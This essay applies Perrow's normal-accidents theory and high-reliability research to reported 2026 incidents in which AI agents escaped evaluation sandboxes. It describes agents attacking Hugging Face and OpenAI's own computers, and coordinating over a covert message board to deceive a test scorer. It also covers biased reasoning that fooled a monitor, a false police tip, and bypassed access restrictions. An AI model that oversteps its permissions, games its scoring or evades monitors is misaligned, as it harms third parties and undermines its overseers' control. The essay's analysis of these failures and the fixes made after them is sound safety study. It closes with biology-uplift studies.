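### Normal accidents

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will have serious accidents no matter how careful their operators are. One of his central examples was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room showed only whether the signal to close the valve had been sent, but the operators took it to mean that the valve was shut. Other instruments suggested that the system held too much water, so they cut back the emergency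 supply, and part of the reactor core melted.

Perrow classified systems by whether their interactions are complex and whether their parts are tightly coupled. Interactions are complex when parts affect one another in ways that designers didn't plan and operators can't easily see. The online shop's cache and database are tightly coupled under heavy load. A university has complex interactions but loose coupling, so there is usually time to recover from a surprise. A dam is tightly coupled but fails in fairly predictable ways. Perrow expected accidents in systems with both properties, and called these accidents "normal" because they come from the system's design, not because they are frequent.

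Adding safety devices may not help, because each one is another part that can interact with the rest. Complex interactions require people on the spot who are free to improvise, while tight coupling requires the opposite, central control and drilled procedures.

Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, objected that some organisations manage both. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power plants with very good safety records, which they called high-reliability organisations. These organisations normally follow strict procedures, but in an emergency they let whoever knows most take charge. Even a junior sailor can stop a landing on a carrier. The organisations also train constantly and investigate small errors before they become large.

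Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a history of accidents and near-accidents with US nuclear weapons, and concluded that the record fitted Perrow's theory better. Perrow's theory is hard to disprove, though, because nobody has a good way to measure complexity or coupling. Engineers can also change both properties. Air traffic controllers, for example, loosen the coupling by keeping aircraft far apart.

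### A harmful package and a security scanner

A test of Claude Mythos 5 shows that an agent can be skilled enough to change a system and still misjudge the effects. In the test, described in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the model had to break into a fictional company's network and retrieve a piece of secret text. Its instructions said it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left a connection open.

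The model published a harmful software package in the public registry for the Python programming language, expecting the fictional company to install it. The registry removed the package after about an hour, but by then 15 real systems had run it. One was a security company's scanner, which installs new packages to check them for malware. The package sent the security company's passwords to the model, which used them to get into more of the company's systems.

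The model had no information that this company existed. The attack got in through the scanner, which was a safety device, and this is the kind of interaction Perrow had in mind.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The largest incident began in a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent has to find and use a flaw in a program to obtain hidden text, called a flag. OpenAI ran each agent in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, without internet access. The agents were supposed to work separately, but they could reach a shared store of software packages, which OpenAI provided so they could install programs without going online.

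OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the problem to 12 May, when an agent in training left a note in the store asking other agents for a missing file. Others found such notes and began to use the store as a message board. By 26 May, agents had also exploited a flaw in the store to reach the internet. Their heavy use crashed the store on 4 July. Rebuilding it deleted the messages, and OpenAI resumed the tests. On 8 July an agent found another way to leave messages, and the message board returned.

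METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, investigated what happened next. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises their findings. Between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity.

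The agents combined previously unreported flaws with passwords that Hugging Face users had accidentally made public. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran commands on 41 of the company's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling one server process to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines.

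### What the agents were after

The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to improve their test scores. Within four hours they had found a way to work out any flag without solving the task. But some had read in the ExploitGym paper that a flag counts only if the agent used the intended flaw. To avoid being caught cheating, they tried to find out how the scorer worked and how to deceive it. Greenblatt reports that this was the most common reason agents gave for joining the attack. Others were looking for solutions to particular tasks, or for passwords and computers that the group could use.

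Their effort was pointless, because OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check which flaw an agent had used. The agents understood Hugging Face's network well enough to take over parts of it, but were wrong about how OpenAI would score their work.

Impossible tasks probably contributed. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one:

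(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to use the board.

The board let separate agents influence one another's actions. One agent had hesitated to run unauthorised code at Hugging Face, reasoning that the task didn't cover an outside company. Another then wrote "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as permission. Some agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. Testing one agent at a time would have missed most of this, because much of the risk came from what the agents told one another.

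### The compromise of OpenAI's research computers

Agents also attacked the company that was testing them. From 9 July, one agent tried to replace a trusted program in the package store with its own version to make its target easier to break into. OpenAI found no evidence that any machine ran the replacement.

On 19 July, agents in a separate test, powered by a different internal model, regained administrator access using keys and code that earlier agents had left in the store. They then took control of a cluster of research computers. They also created connections that may have exposed a small part of OpenAI's internal systems to the internet. OpenAI later removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. The incident did not affect customer data.

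This kind of delayed effect makes a system hard to secure. The second group of agents didn't need contact with the first, and shutting down the first group would not have removed the risk.

### Warnings that didn't stop the tests

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings. An internal team noticed the message board and some forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June, employees investigating a security alert traced it to ExploitGym agents and their board, but on-call staff advised that the test didn't have to stop. The managers who handled the crash in July didn't realise how important the board was.

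Researchers who study high-reliability organisations would see a familiar failure here: people noticed small problems, but no one with authority stopped the work in response. The speed of the attack supports Perrow's more pessimistic view, because even an excellent team would have had only hours to act. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, eight days after agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers.

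OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The estimate may be optimistic, because the company improved its monitors after studying the incident. The June warning also shows that an alert is of little use unless someone stops the test.

Much of this account depends on OpenAI. Fortune (2026) notes that the company asked METR and Redwood to examine only events from 7 to 13 July. Their agreement also excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and the full extent of the damage.

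### Misunderstanding or the wrong goal

An agent that attacks a real company may have mistaken it for part of a test, or it may have known the company was real and attacked anyway. Better information can correct a mistake like the first but may not change the agent's goals.

In July, Anthropic thought its own incidents were closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' values, because the models had described the real internet as a simulation. It revised this view in September after more tests, in which it restarted the models partway through the recorded attacks, changed the evidence they saw, and checked whether they behaved differently.

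| Model | What its reasoning said about the target | What the tests showed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company that was part of the exercise | It attacked much less often when it saw clues that nobody had authorised the attack |
| Internal research model | Part of a copy of the internet | It stopped when it realised that the target was real, but kept attacking in most reruns |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Part of a simulation | Clearer signs that the internet was real changed little, and only unambiguous evidence stopped it |

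Opus 4.7's error was largely a misunderstanding about permission. Mythos 5's result is more worrying, because its stated belief seems to have had little effect on what it did. Other copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same evidence without the history of the attack were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in a way that lets it continue.

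Biased reasoning can also defeat a safeguard. One of Anthropic's newer monitors, which reads a model's reasoning after the fact, would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because the reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. Other monitors, which block actions as they happen, caught the attack.

The agents at OpenAI mostly fall into the second group. Some wrote that the attack was probably unauthorised but carried on with it. They chose Hugging Face because they were mistaken about the scorer, but they were already trying to cheat.

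### How often it happens

Anthropic first searched 141,006 test runs in which a model might have reached the internet, and found six in which the model had broken into real systems. That is about one in 23,500, but a company that runs this many tests should still expect a few incidents. Four of the six runs came from the same badly designed task, so fixing one task can prevent several break-ins. A later search that began with about 481 million transcripts confirmed these incidents and one more that Anthropic had found in the meantime.

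The rate was far higher in one test by AISI, which had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access and turned off its cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. With so few runs, the true rate for that test could be from about 11% to 35%. The result is weak evidence about ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to attack anything.

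### Unintended actions on real websites

In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four kinds of milder cases: exploiting a basic flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form, getting around a restriction on data, and getting around limits on a tool for reading web pages. Some cases involved US government websites. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal.

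Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes several cases. In one, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on random web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder and had a form for tips, so the model wrote that it might have seen someone matching the description, though the page contained no description. The model's instructions ruled out creating accounts and making purchases but didn't mention forms. The police marked the tip as spam, and Anthropic discovered it 72 days later.

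Anthropic thinks the model was only producing example content and wasn't trying to mislead anyone. If so, it failed to understand that a form on a live website has an effect outside the exercise. In another case, Claude Mythos 5 used an access token from a state agency's public dashboard to query a database without paying the required fee. Here the model understood the system well enough to get around the restriction, so the failure is closer to pursuing the wrong goal. Anthropic attributes most of the cases to persistence, in which a model works around whatever is blocking its task instead of stopping.

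Training may encourage this. OpenAI found that attempts to probe off-limits systems became more common during one of the training runs behind the Hugging Face model, and that some of these attempts had earned rewards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a more direct test, in which researchers trained a model on 80 real training tasks that allowed cheating. In simulations, the trained model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other organisations' systems. The same model before this training and several released models didn't misbehave to the same degree. This is good evidence that rewarding cheating can cause such behaviour, but it doesn't show how much such rewards contributed to the real incidents.

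### What the companies changed

OpenAI shut down the research model, blocked ExploitGym and isolated its sandboxes more strictly. It now requires monitoring of models' reasoning in all training and tests that give tools to models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. If staff can't show within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false, they have to pause the work. The company is also training models to stop and report when a task is broken or impossible.

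Anthropic added software that blocks escape attempts before the tool call runs. It asks testing partners to check that every task is solvable and to state which systems are off limits. The instructions should also say "you should not access the internet" instead of "you do not have internet access", since a model that finds the factual claim is false may think this is part of the exercise. After the October cases, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring works.

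Most of these changes loosen the coupling between agents and other systems, or give people more time to act. Like the spacing of aircraft, they allow for errors more than they try to eliminate them. They also follow high-reliability organisations in giving people clearer authority to stop a test. Perrow's warning about safety devices still applies, because the package store was part of the barrier between the agents and the internet.

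Better models and harnesses also reduce harmful actions. In a simulated version of the package incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. OpenAI found that its normal product harness and instructions could make attacks on infrastructure during ExploitGym more than 100 times rarer. Both results come from artificial tests, and Anthropic warns that the models may behave differently on real systems.

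### Biological tools and laboratories

Misuse of scientific tools differs from an accident because a person intends the harm. Biological design programs can predict a protein's shape or propose new sequences, and agents can call them like any other tool. Automated laboratories let software order experiments that robots carry out. The main worry is that agents could give untrained people abilities that once took years to learn.

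The gains on computer-based work can be large. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), by researchers at Scale AI, the biosecurity group SecureBio and elsewhere, found that novices who could use language models were about four times as accurate on questions relevant to biosecurity as novices who had only the internet. Models working alone often did better than the novices using them, so some participants failed to make full use of the help. But the tasks were benchmark questions, and a correct answer doesn't show that someone could carry out the work.

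*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a trial run by the research group Active Site, randomly assigned 153 novices to do hands-on laboratory tasks with or without language models. The tasks together resemble part of the work of producing a virus. Both groups could use the internet. Of those with models, 5.2% completed the whole workflow, compared with 6.6% of those without, a difference of about one person.

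The people with models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, though chance could explain this. The researchers estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Because so few people finished, a trial of this size would probably have missed even a doubling of the completion rate. The trial is therefore good evidence against a very large effect from mid-2025 models, but not against a moderate one. It also can't show what effect the much stronger models of late 2026 would have.

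Hands-on laboratory work requires materials, equipment, time and skills that are hard to learn from text, such as keeping samples uncontaminated and noticing early that an experiment is going wrong. Automated laboratories can take over some of this work. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had designed experiments for an automated laboratory that tested more than 36,000 mixtures for making proteins outside living cells. The best mixture cut the cost of making protein by 40% compared with the previous best published result. People still loaded the materials and looked after the equipment.

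The project had no comparison group of scientists using the same robots, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the model and how much from the number of experiments. It was also legitimate work on a harmless protein, in a laboratory whose owners knew what they were running. Someone with harmful aims would have to get an order past such a laboratory or build one. How much protection this gives depends on how carefully automated laboratories and synthetic DNA suppliers check their customers and orders.
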